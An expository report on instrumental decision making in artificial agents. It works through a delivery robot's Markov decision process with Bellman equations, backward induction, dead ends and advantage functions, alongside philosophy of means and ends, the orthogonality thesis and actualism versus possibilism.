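# Instrumental decision making in artificial agents

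## What an instrumental decision is

An agent decides instrumentally when it picks an option because that option serves its goal. A traveller who leaves home early to catch a train decides instrumentally, as does a chess program that sacrifices a pawn to win the game. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. Philosophers call the subject instrumental rationality, while economists and computer scientists mostly call it decision theory or planning and use somewhat different terms.

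The definition depends heavily on the word "because". If someone carries an umbrella purely out of habit and it rains, the umbrella is useful, but its usefulness played no part in the choice to carry it. A rough test is whether the agent would still have chosen the option if it had not expected that option to help.

### Means, ends and value

An end is what the agent is trying to bring about, and a means is something it does to bring the end about. A means can cause its end, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes other relations too. Playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, registering for a conference fulfils a precondition for attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have kept a pupil from finishing the school year. A means needs only some chance of helping to bring about the end.

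The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) considers how somebody might explain why it is good to help people in need. Helping is good because it meets people's needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. At some point, the only answer left is that something "just is" good. Everything before that point has instrumental value, the value something has because it helps bring about something else that is valued. The last thing has final value. An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake.

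Older writing often says "intrinsic" where this report says "final". Korsgaard (1996) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* that this usage conflates two distinctions. The first is between final and instrumental goods, which people value as ends or as means. The second is between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, which depends on whether a thing has its value in itself or through its relations to other things. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may prize for its own sake because of the part it plays in their lives. The pan is also useful for frying eggs, so one object can have both final and instrumental value.

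Moral philosophers ask which things deserve to be valued for their own sake. When we describe an artificial agent, we call a goal final if the agent pursues it for its own sake, whether or not the goal deserves it. One agent's final goal can be instrumental for another. For example, a courier robot's final goal may be to deliver a parcel, while the customer wants the parcel for the medicine inside it.

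### The robot and its loop

A delivery robot stands at a depot with a low battery and a parcel due in 3 hours. The bridge route to the customer takes 1 hour and the road takes 2. The bridge is open now, but each hour it closes with probability 0.2 and then stays closed. A later closure does not stop a robot that has already started across. On a low battery, a trip succeeds with probability 0.6 by the bridge and 0.2 by the road. On a full battery, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.7. Charging takes 1 hour. A failed trip leaves the robot stranded.

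The standard picture of such a problem is a loop in which the agent observes the world, chooses an action, changes the world by acting, and repeats. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by numerical rewards), counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, which normally includes even a robot's own motors. The delivery robot's battery is therefore part of the environment, however well the robot knows its charge.

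A *world state* describes everything at one moment that matters to the decision. For the robot, it consists of where the robot and parcel are, how full the battery is, whether the bridge is open and how many hours remain. It leaves out the parcel's colour, which doesn't affect the decision. The state must also include anything in the past that still makes a difference. For example, if a battery that had already failed today were more likely to fail again, the state would have to include that earlier failure. A state that meets this condition has what the chapter calls the Markov property, which means that knowing the earlier history as well would not improve predictions of what comes next.

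An *option* is something the agent can choose to do now, including waiting. Options vary with the state, since a robot facing a closed bridge cannot choose to cross it. The *transition model* then gives the probabilities of the next world state, given the present state and the option taken. In symbols it is $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking option $a$ in state $s$, and for any one state and option these probabilities add up to 1. From the robot's starting state the model looks like this:

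| Option | Time taken | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | 1 hour | parcel delivered (0.6) or robot stranded (0.4) |
| Take the road | 2 hours | parcel delivered (0.2) or robot stranded (0.8) |
| Charge | 1 hour | full battery at the depot, with the bridge open (0.8) or closed (0.2) |
| Wait an hour | 1 hour | low battery at the depot, with the bridge open (0.8) or closed (0.2) |

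The steps differ in length, which is fine because a step can be any stage between one decision and the next. The bridge's closing is an exogenous change, which happens whatever the agent does. It appears in the last two rows because the robot is still at the depot when the closing matters.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every state it may reach. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, where the policy $\pi$ takes the agent's internal state $s_t$ at time $t$ and returns an action $a_t$. One policy for the robot is to charge first, then cross if the bridge is still open and take the road if it has closed. By contrast, "charge, then cross" is a fixed sequence of steps, which fails in the one case in five where the bridge closes during charging. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* notes more generally that an agent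 under uncertainty should plan to react. What it should do now depends on what it will do later, and that depends on what it will have observed by then. For example, charging is worth more to a robot that will check the bridge afterwards than to one that will head for it regardless.

All this assumes that the robot can see the bridge and read its own battery. *Decision Processes*, a section of the same textbook, calls such a problem fully observable. In a partially observable problem, the agent has to infer the state from its record of past observations, actions and rewards.

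The *horizon* is how far into the future an agent counts outcomes. The robot's horizon is 3 hours. If it were 1 hour, charging would be pointless, because the robot could not charge and then complete a delivery in that time. Getting stranded would be worse with a horizon of a week than with one of 3 hours, because the robot would also miss the following days' parcels.

The last component is the *utility function*, which assigns each world state a number for how well it meets the agent's goal. The simplest one for the robot assigns each state at the deadline 1 if the customer has the parcel and 0 if not. Under this function, the best choice is to charge first, which gives a 0.9 chance of delivery on time, compared with 0.6 for crossing at once.

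### Whose goal is it?

The word "goal" has been ambiguous so far. Suppose a company trains delivery robots by rewarding each on-time delivery, and three of the trained robots at the same depot all roll over to the charger. The first charges in order to deliver the parcel. The second has come to pursue a full battery for its own sake, because full batteries and successful deliveries went together throughout its training. The third pursues nothing, but its training left it with a fixed link from the low-battery sensor to the charging routine, and that link happens to be useful.

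On-time delivery is the design objective in all three cases, meaning the company selected for it, but only one robot has it as its own goal. The robots behave alike as long as charging helps the delivery, and differently when it stops helping. Given a parcel due in 1 hour and an open bridge, the robot with delivery as its own goal sets out at once on its low battery, while the other two go and charge. (Such cases are much harder to tell apart in real AI systems, because we can't stipulate what is going on inside them.) The same distinction applies in biology. Insects maintain complex societies through evolved instincts, and an ant's behaviour can serve the colony without the ant having the colony's success as a goal.

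Reinforcement learning textbooks can obscure this, because they define the agent's goal through the reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent's goal is to maximise the expected sum of the rewards it receives, $R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$, where $T$ is the final step. This definition works well for mathematics, but it would need evidence as a claim about what a trained system is trying to achieve. The chapter places the computation of rewards in the environment, outside the agent, so the reward is at least not the same object as whatever the system has come to pursue.

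The chapter also warns designers against rewarding the means. A chess program should get reward only for winning. If it also gets reward for capturing pieces, it may find ways to capture them even while losing the game. Similarly, if a company rewarded its delivery robots for every charge because charged robots deliver more parcels, charging would become an end in itself, and the robots might never leave the depot.

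### Coherent means and best means

Philosophers have mostly used a modest standard for what counts as getting an instrumental decision wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality formulates it, an agent violates some requirement if it intends an end, believes that it will achieve the end only if it now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means.

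The conditions apply to fewer cases than they seem to. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows that this will hurt need not intend the pain, because she expects to pull the tooth whether or not she intends to hurt anybody. She does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student who intends to graduate need not yet intend to file the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. By the same reasoning, a robot that intends to deliver its parcel can sit in the depot with 3 hours left without being incoherent. With 1 hour left and the bridge open, it is incoherent unless it sets out or gives up the intention to deliver.

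On a widely held reading, an agent can satisfy the norm by giving up the end. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If the norm required him to intend the means, it would require him to intend a murder. Defenders of this "wide-scope" reading say that the norm rules out only the combination of having that intention and belief while not intending the killing. He can therefore comply equally well by giving up the aim of staying in power or by revising his belief about what that requires. Philosophers still dispute whether this formulation is right, and whether anyone has a reason to be coherent for its own sake.

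The norm is far too weak, though, to determine which option the robot should choose. It applies only to means the agent believes necessary, and the robot has hardly any of those. The robot must leave the depot at some point, but it need not charge or use the bridge. A robot that takes the road immediately on a low battery, with a 0.2 chance of arriving, does not violate the norm.

The stronger demand is to choose the *best* means, given how likely each one is to work and what other drawbacks it has. Decision theory deals with this demand, and some people regard it as simply the theory of instrumental rationality. It requires much more of the agent, who needs probabilities for the outcomes of every option and a way of comparing those outcomes. But it can also be applied to awkward cases such as Jackson and Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate. He ought to review a certain book, and he can do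 so only if he accepts the commission, but if he accepts he will very probably never write the review. Philosophers disagree about whether he ought to accept. A decision theorist would want to know how small his chance of writing it is, and what happens to the review if he declines.

Neither standard requires true beliefs. The encyclopedia's example is a person who wants a gin and tonic and pours petrol, thinking it is gin. The choice coheres with the person's beliefs, but acting on it would be terrible. A robot that heads for the bridge because of a false report that it is open has also made an instrumental decision. Neither standard requires a good end, either. A madman who wants a nuclear war and presses the button he knows will start one may be perfectly coherent.

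### Skill at means, and which ends it serves

The philosopher Nick Bostrom based a thesis about AI on this separation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use that word to mean more than this. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except on Tuesdays, so he prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that such a man might still be an excellent planner.

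Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. For example, suppose the robot keeps its transition model and its planning, but its utility function is replaced with one that assigns 1 to every state in which the parcel has *not* arrived by the deadline. The new robot would understand bridges and batteries exactly as well as the old one did, but it would stay in the depot.

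Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, which leaves open how hard it would be to build a capable system with a chosen goal. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

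*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws on biology to argue against the well-known scenario in which a superintelligent machine, built to make paperclips, converts the whole Earth into them. The paper calls such scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. In evolved creatures the two developed together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

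That seems right about organisms, and Bostrom would expect an evolved alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring. But he denies that an artificial mind need care about any of them, and facts about how animals came to be intelligent do not show that a capable planner with a bizarre goal is impossible. Those facts are evidence about which combinations of skill and goal a given process of evolution or training is likely to produce, a question the orthogonality thesis does little to answer. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis in a more practical form, as the claim that training a system that is very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. This claim could be true even if intelligence and values always develop together, as long as the resulting values are not always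 the same.

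## Working out how each option changes the chance of success

The delivery robot's 0.9 chance of arriving on time if it charges first is calculated by working backwards from the deadline. Before that, somebody has to list the options, choose the variables that describe a state, write down the transition model and fix the horizon. This preparation takes most of the judgement, since the calculation itself is arithmetic.

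### Setting up the problem

The standard format is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the options available in each state, a transition model with the Markov property, a way of scoring outcomes and a horizon. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) shows that most of the planning models used in AI are special cases of the MDP. The score here is whether the robot reaches its goal, so it doesn't distinguish degrees of success, such as a parcel that arrives slightly late.

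Including more detail in the state variables usually improves the predictions, but it also multiplies the states. The robot's battery is low or full, the bridge is open or closed, and there are 1, 2 or 3 hours left, which makes 12 states at the depot. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles that number, so ten more would make 12,288. The running example of Boutilier and colleagues is an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory, and its six variables give 400 states.

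The transition model has to cover exogenous change as well as the effects of the option. During an hour at the charger, the battery fills and the bridge may close. Neither affects the other, so the modeller can model the two changes separately and multiply their probabilities. This gets harder when the timing within a step matters. If new mail arrives during the same step in which the office robot goes to collect it, whether the robot leaves with the mail depends on which happened first. Sometimes simultaneous events have an effect that neither order would produce. If the robot or somebody else lifts one side of a table, the glass of water on it spills, but if they lift opposite sides at once, the water stays in the glass. The delivery robot's model also needs a rule for how events combine, so it specifies that a later closure of the bridge does not stop a robot already crossing.

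### Calculating back from the deadline

Let $P^*(s)$ be the robot's prospects in state $s$, meaning the probability that it reaches the goal from there if it makes the best choice at every step. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the prospects of a state to those of the states that may follow it:

$$P^*(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \; \sum_{s' \in S} p(s' \mid s, a)\, P^*(s')$$

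Here $S$ is the set of all states, $A(s)$ is the set of options available in state $s$, $a$ is one of those options, and $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition model. For each option, the sum multiplies the probability of each next state $s'$ by the prospects there and adds the results. The "max" then takes the option with the highest total.

The equation also needs known values for states where the outcome is settled. $P^*(s)$ is 1 if the customer has the parcel by the deadline, and 0 if the robot is stranded or time has run out without the parcel arriving. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, call this problem MAXPROB, because it maximises the probability of reaching the goal and ignores the cost of the attempt. Dropping the "max" and always using the option $\pi(s)$ gives $P^{\pi}(s)$, the value function of the policy $\pi$.

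The state includes the hours left, and every option takes at least an hour, so the right-hand side always refers to states nearer the deadline. One can therefore work out the chance of success for states with 1 hour left, then 2, then 3, a method called backward induction.

With 1 hour left, only the bridge is quick enough, so the robot's prospects are 0.6 on a low battery and 0.95 on a full one if the bridge is open, and 0 if it is closed. With 2 hours left, a low battery and an open bridge, charging leads to a full battery with 1 hour left. The bridge will still be open with probability 0.8, so charging gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.76. The same steps fill in the rest of this table:

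| State at the depot | 1 hour left | 2 hours left | 3 hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery, bridge open | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Low battery, bridge closed | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Full battery, bridge open | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Full battery, bridge closed | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The robot starts in the top row with 3 hours left. Charging takes it to a full battery with 2 hours left, which gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. Waiting an hour takes it to a low battery with 2 hours left, which gives 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.648. For a low battery and an open bridge, the options compare like this:

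| Hours left | Leave by the bridge | Leave by the road | Charge | Wait an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Charging is the best option until the last hour, when it becomes useless. (How much charging improves the robot's prospects depends on the alternative one compares it with.)

The same calculation shows which numbers affect the decision. Suppose the bridge closes each hour with probability $q$ instead of 0.2. With 2 hours left, charging gives $0.95(1-q)$, which beats the 0.60 from leaving at once only if $q$ is below about 0.37. With 3 hours left, charging gives $0.95(1-q) + 0.70q$, because the extra hour leaves enough time to take the road on a full battery if the bridge closes. This is never below 0.70, so the robot should charge however likely the bridge is to close. A fourth hour would not improve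 the robot's chances, since it has no reason to stay at the depot once it is charged.

Without the deadline, the Bellman equation can have more than one solution. Suppose a fully charged robot faces a closed bridge and has unlimited time. It can take the road, with a 0.7 chance of success, or wait, which leaves it in the same state. If we set its chance of success in that state to 1, then waiting also has a value of 1 and the equation holds, even though a robot that waits forever never delivers anything. The correct value is 0.7. Kolobov and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds and removes such traps before accepting a solution.

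### What goes on the list of options

The second table gives the chance of success for each single act, assuming the robot chooses well afterwards. Charging with 3 hours left gives a 0.90 chance, but only 0.76 if the robot would take the bridge no matter what.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* represents such problems as decision trees, which branch at every choice and chance event. A strategy, the tree's version of a policy, fixes the probability of each final outcome. The agent can compare whole strategies at the start, or compare only its next moves and rate each one by the best strategy still open after it. These methods agree if the agent will choose well later. Professor Procrastinate won't, because he would probably never write the review he had agreed to write. A planner that expects this of its later self can treat the later behaviour as one more event in the transition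 model, which makes agreeing to write the review look much worse.

Choosing which acts to list is also harder than it seems. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone who finds a shrub and isn't sure whether its berries are blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are in fact blueberries, so she can eat a blueberry. But "eat a blueberry" can't be one of the options she compares, because blueberries don't cause tutsan poisoning, and her calculation would leave out the risk. Similarly, if the delivery robot's options included "cross the bridge and arrive", that option would have a success probability of 1. The table should instead list "set out across the bridge", which succeeds with probability 0.6.

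This suggests describing options without assuming anything the agent is unsure of. But the descriptions must also be specific enough to tell the available acts apart. Schwarz borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and in effect chooses among thousands of slightly different postures. The marksman couldn't describe any of these postures exactly, let alone be certain that he could adopt it.

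One popular reply is that the real options are inner acts, such as trying or deciding to do something. Schwarz thinks this is on the right track but doesn't solve the problem. "Decide to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish between the thousands of postures the shooter could take, and people can be unsure even of what they are able to decide.

Schwarz's own proposal starts from a robot whose attempt to move left may fail because of a slippery floor or a glass wall. The robot's options are labels for the commands it can send to its motors, and these labels contain no information about what the commands will achieve. The robot learns from experience how likely each result is under different conditions. Schwarz notes that AI researchers already build agents roughly this way, with a transition model that links commands to results.

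Under the proposal, an agent that doubts its own abilities should keep the command on the list and put the doubt into the transition model. Suppose the delivery robot suspects that the charger is permanently broken, and can find out only by working on it for an hour. If the charger works, the attempt is worth 0.90. If it doesn't, the robot has lost an hour and must leave on a low battery, which is worth 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.52. Leaving at once is worth 0.60, so the robot should try the charger if the chance that it works is above about 0.21.

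Schwarz's account doesn't cover every case, as he acknowledges. For example, a demon might strike an agent down whenever it notices that the agent is about to decide to turn left. The agent never completes that decision, so the probability of being struck down *given* that it decides to turn left is zero, and the calculation leaves out the danger. Schwarz excludes such cases by restricting decision theory to agents in full control of their decisions. That restriction would also exclude, for example, a robot with a safety monitor that cuts the power just before certain commands go out.

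### Waiting while the world changes

Waiting is an option because the world can change while the agent does nothing. It is never the delivery robot's best option, since the only thing that changes by itself is the bridge, which can close but cannot reopen. If a closed bridge could reopen, a fully charged robot with 2 hours left would do better to wait an hour than to take the road, provided that the chance of reopening within that hour was above about 0.74.

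Where an agent waits can also matter. Boutilier and colleagues point out that their office robot should wait in the coffee room if requests for coffee are frequent and the penalty for leaving them unmet is high. A plan whose only goal is a state with a tidy laboratory and no outstanding requests can't produce this behaviour, because the plan ends once it reaches that state, while mail and requests keep arriving.

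An agent that waits must also choose how long to wait. In *Learning to Wait* (2025), a task of unknown length is already running in the background, and a language model can either sleep for a period it chooses or check whether the task has finished. It should check rarely without sleeping far past the end. A late check does little harm if the thing the agent is waiting for stays true, as it does in most tasks in *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents monitor for outside events. Checking late matters more with the open bridge, because a robot that looks too late finds it closed.

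The standard MDP also assumes that nothing changes while the agent decides. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, drops this assumption and lets the physical world keep changing while the robot's software computes. If the delivery robot needed an hour to work out the tables above, it would in effect have chosen to wait, and its chance of success would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.648.

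*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the time a language model agent spends generating its answer reduces its success on time-sensitive tasks. The agents used a simulated smartphone whose clock kept running while the model generated. In one task, the agent has to ask some colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within 3 minutes. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed 0.0% of the time-sensitive tasks, but 34.4% when the researchers stopped counting generation time. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 8.1% to 26.7%.

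More reasoning made GPT-5 better overall but worse against the clock:

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Average over all task types | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 18.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 34.6% | 2.3% |
| High | 42.1% | 0.0% |

The models date from 2025, so their scores are poor evidence of what current systems can do, but any agent that deliberates in real time faces the same trade-off. GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the tasks when thinking took no time, so slow thinking was not the only problem. Some tasks also required several actions at almost the same moment, which the test software could not fully support.

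### Where the calculation goes wrong

A planner can do the arithmetic perfectly and still choose badly because of a mistake in the set-up.

One such mistake is to leave out a state variable. If the robot's state omits the hours left, "low battery, bridge open" is a single state, and a policy must assign it the same action every time. If that action is charging, the robot will charge even with 1 hour left and lose a 0.6 chance of delivering. Boutilier and colleagues suggest adding the clock time to the state in problems with deadlines, though this increases the number of states and makes the model more cumbersome.

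Omitting the bridge produces an error that is harder to see. The robot would charge, head for the bridge whether or not it was still open, and expect to succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Over many days it would deliver 76% of its parcels, as predicted, so checking the average would not reveal the error. Sorting the days by whether the bridge was open after charging would show 95% success on the days it was open and none on the days it was closed. A robot that tracked whether the bridge was open could have succeeded with probability 0.90.

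The Markov property suggests a general test for whether the recorded state is missing something. Among cases with the same recorded state and chosen option, nothing earlier in the record should help predict what happened next. An hour-old traffic report about the bridge would help, for instance, so the state is incomplete. The test can't detect a missing variable that never changed while the records were being made.

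The horizon may also be too short. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) describes agents that look ahead by at most a fixed number of actions. If the delivery robot looked only 1 hour ahead, it would see no benefit in charging and would leave at once. If it looked 2 hours ahead with 3 hours left, it would rate charging at 0.76, which is too low but still high enough for it to make the right choice. Suppose the bridge closes with probability 0.5 each hour. Looking 2 hours ahead, the robot would then rate charging at 0.475 and leave, although the full 3-hour calculation gives 0.825. A short horizon can therefore work for a long time and then fail when conditions change.

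In another example, from Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot always succeeds in delivering mail, but each attempt to deliver coffee succeeds with probability only 0.3. Delivering mail earns 1 point for each stage with no mail waiting, and delivering coffee earns 3 points per stage. With two actions left, the robot should fetch the mail, which has an expected score of 1, compared with 0.9 for coffee. With three actions left, it should fetch the coffee, because it will have two attempts at delivering it, giving an expected score of 2.43, compared with 2.0 for mail.

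A simple way to check whether the horizon is too short is to lengthen it by one step and see whether the first choice changes. A change shows that the horizon was too short, but it may still be too short even if the choice stays the same. For example, with a closing probability of 0.5, the delivery robot leaves at once whether it looks 1 or 2 hours ahead, and changes its decision only when it looks 3 hours ahead.

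The remaining mistake is to overlook a *dead end*, which Kolobov and colleagues define as a state from which even the best policy has no chance of reaching the goal, so that $P^*(s) = 0$. A stranded robot is in an obvious dead end. A robot at the depot with a full battery, a closed bridge and 1 hour left is in a less obvious one. The lowest probability of ending up in a dead end that any policy can achieve from state $s$ is $1 - P^*(s)$. For the robot at the start, this is 0.10, so no policy is certain to avoid dead ends.

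*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes these states from dead ends for one particular policy. With 2 hours left and the bridge closed, a charged robot that only uses the bridge has no chance of success, but switching to a policy that takes the road would give it a 0.70 chance.

Backward induction assigns zero to every dead end only if the transition model is right. Suppose the robot wrongly assumes that a failed bridge trip brings it back to the depot an hour later, still on a low battery. With 2 hours left, it would count on a second attempt if the bridge stayed open, and rate leaving at once at 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.792. This is higher than the 0.76 from charging, so it would leave. Since a failed trip actually allows no second attempt, the robot would deliver 60% of the time instead of the 79% it predicted. The gap would show up in its delivery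 record, as would the fact that no robot ever came back from a failed trip.

Some planning methods assume that there are no dead ends. The classic *stochastic shortest path* problem is to find the way to a goal with the lowest expected cost, and it requires that some policy reaches the goal from every state with certainty. Otherwise, the expected cost from a dead end is infinite, and the usual algorithm, which updates the cost of every state until the values stop changing, never finishes. Kolobov and colleagues note that checking a model for dead ends can itself be difficult.

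Two ways of planning have been proposed for problems where dead ends are unavoidable. The first assigns failure a finite penalty. For example, someone who remembers on the day that they have a ticket for a concert in another city could hire a business jet or take a cheap flight with a connection they may miss. Missing the concert would lose them only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight makes sense. The second is for failures that no saving could justify, such as deaths on an Everest expedition. The planner first maximises the probability of success, then compares costs only among the policies that achieve that maximum.

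A finite penalty for dead ends can make a state look worse than a dead end even when success is still possible from it. Suppose a dead end costs 100, and another state offers one last attempt that costs 10.1 and succeeds with probability 0.1. The expected cost of that state is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent accept the penalty and give up whenever continuing would cost at least as much.

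Giving up can also make sense for an agent that puts the probability of success first. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a method in which costs count until the target is out of reach, and then the agent takes a "giving up" action that ends the run. Under this method, the delivery robot would stay at the depot if the bridge were closed with 1 hour left, because a 2-hour trip by road could only leave it stranded or late.

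## Deciding which options are instrumentally conducive

Charging first gives the delivery robot a 0.90 chance of arriving on time. To know how much charging helps, we also need to know its chance if it doesn't charge first. An option is *instrumentally conducive* if it gives the agent better prospects than a stated alternative (the *baseline*) would, given a stated rule for what the agent does afterwards.

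In symbols, let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the agent's prospects if it takes option $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, P^{\pi}(s')$$

The contribution of $a$ relative to a baseline option $b$ is then

$$C^{\pi}(s,a,b) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,b)$$

and $a$ is conducive relative to $b$, under $\pi$, if this difference is positive. For example, if the robot chooses well after its first step, charging contributes 0.90 − 0.648 = 0.252 relative to waiting an hour.

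### Choosing a baseline

If the robot sets out across the bridge at once, it succeeds with probability 0.60. This is 0.40 higher than if it takes the road, 0.048 lower than if it waits (and chooses well later), and 0.30 lower than if it charges. People who disagree about whether leaving now "helps" may be comparing it with different alternatives.

The right baseline depends on the question. Charging now adds 0.252 compared with waiting an hour, after which the charger is still available. A company deciding whether to install a charger needs to compare having one with not having one. Without a charger, the robot's best option is to leave by the bridge immediately, so the charger adds 0.30.

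Comparing the agent's prospects before and after it acts is misleading when the world changes by itself. Suppose the bridge closes while the robot is charging. The robot's chance of success falls from 0.90 to 0.70, so charging looks harmful, but the bridge would have closed anyway. A robot that had waited would now have a chance of only 0.20, so charging added 0.50. If the bridge stays open, charging adds 0.95 − 0.76 = 0.19. Weighting these two figures by their probabilities gives 0.252 again.

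The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's account of action includes a comparison with not acting. According to *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022), he took acting to be interfering with the course of nature, and one of his four basic types of action is preserving a state of affairs. Preserving a state leaves it unchanged, so a before-and-after comparison would show no effect, but it counts as an action because the state would otherwise have ended.

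The baseline must also serve the same end. In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, White gives the example of someone who would get to work faster by driving than by walking. This is a reason to drive to work rather than walk there, but not a reason to drive to work rather than walk to the park.

Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of this kind, called the *advantage function*. Its baseline is whatever the policy would do on average in that state:

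$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - P^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the robot's policy is to leave at once, by the bridge if it is open and by the road if not. From the start, this policy succeeds with probability 0.60, so charging has an advantage of 0.30 and waiting has an advantage of −0.08. A positive advantage means the robot would do better to take that option in this state and keep the rest of its policy. Under the best policy, no option has a positive advantage, and charging has an advantage of zero because the policy already chooses it.

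The advantage function can also be positive for a mediocre option. Suppose the robot picks its first step at random from the four options and chooses well afterwards. Its average chance of success is 0.587, so leaving by the bridge, which has a 0.60 chance of success, has an advantage of 0.013. A training method that makes options with positive advantages more likely would at first slightly raise the probability that the robot leaves by the bridge. But charging has an advantage of 0.313, so the probability of charging would rise much faster. As the robot charged more often, its average chance of success would rise above 0.60 and the bridge's advantage would become negative.

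### Helpful, best, necessary and sufficient

An option is best if no other option gives better prospects. It is necessary if the agent cannot reach the goal without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the goal. For the robot at the start, charging is best but not necessary, since 60% of trips across the bridge succeed without it. It isn't sufficient either, because even a robot that chooses well after charging fails 10% of the time.

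A necessary step may contribute very little to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality compares the unreliable Professor Procrastinate with Professor Dispatch, who would very probably write a review he had agreed to write. Both must accept the commission to write the review, but accepting improves Dispatch's chance of writing it far more.

A sufficient step may contribute nothing compared with leaving it out. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would also relieve the pain. The second drug would be part of the cause of the relief, but the patient would have been relieved without it.

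An option that helps achieve a means to an end does not always serve the end itself. Suppose Kenny needs both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would give him a loaf, but it would use up all the flour, leaving none for the cake. For the same reason, it isn't enough for the delivery robot to check that an option fills its battery. With 1 hour left, charging fills the battery but reduces the chance of delivery from 0.60 to 0.

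Some philosophers use a weaker test with no baseline. On a principle of Niko Kolodny's that White discusses, an agent has a reason to take a step if the step has some chance of helping to bring about an end the agent has reason to pursue. The reason is stronger when that chance is higher or the end matters more. By this test, the robot at the start has some reason to take the road, which succeeds with probability 0.2. But if the robot chooses well later, the road isn't conducive relative to any other option on its list.

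### What the agent will do next

Crossing the bridge leaves the robot with no further choices, so it is worth 0.60 under any policy. The value of waiting depends on what the robot will do afterwards. If it will charge as long as the bridge is still open, waiting is worth 0.648. If it will drive off uncharged by whichever route is open, waiting is worth 0.52, the same as losing an hour to a broken charger. Waiting is therefore better than crossing now only if the robot will charge later.

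Now suppose another robot is using the charger for the next hour. Our robot could wait and then charge, but its software would in fact make it drive off uncharged. Should it wait?

Moral philosophers have argued about questions like this since the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) defines *actualism* as roughly the view that an agent ought to take the option that would lead to the best outcome, given what the agent would then go on to do. *Possibilism* is the view that an agent ought to take an option if that option is part of the best series of acts the agent could perform over the rest of its life. An actualist would evaluate the robot's options with $Q^{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the policy the robot actually has, and conclude that it should leave. A possibilist would use $Q^{*}$, which assumes the best possible policy from then on,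 and conclude that it should wait.

Holly Smith devised the original Professor Procrastinate case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of it in 1986. In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student wants Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If he agrees and comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, somebody else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. But if he agreed, he would not actually comment, and the student would get no job. Actualists conclude that he ought to decline, and possibilists that he ought to agree.

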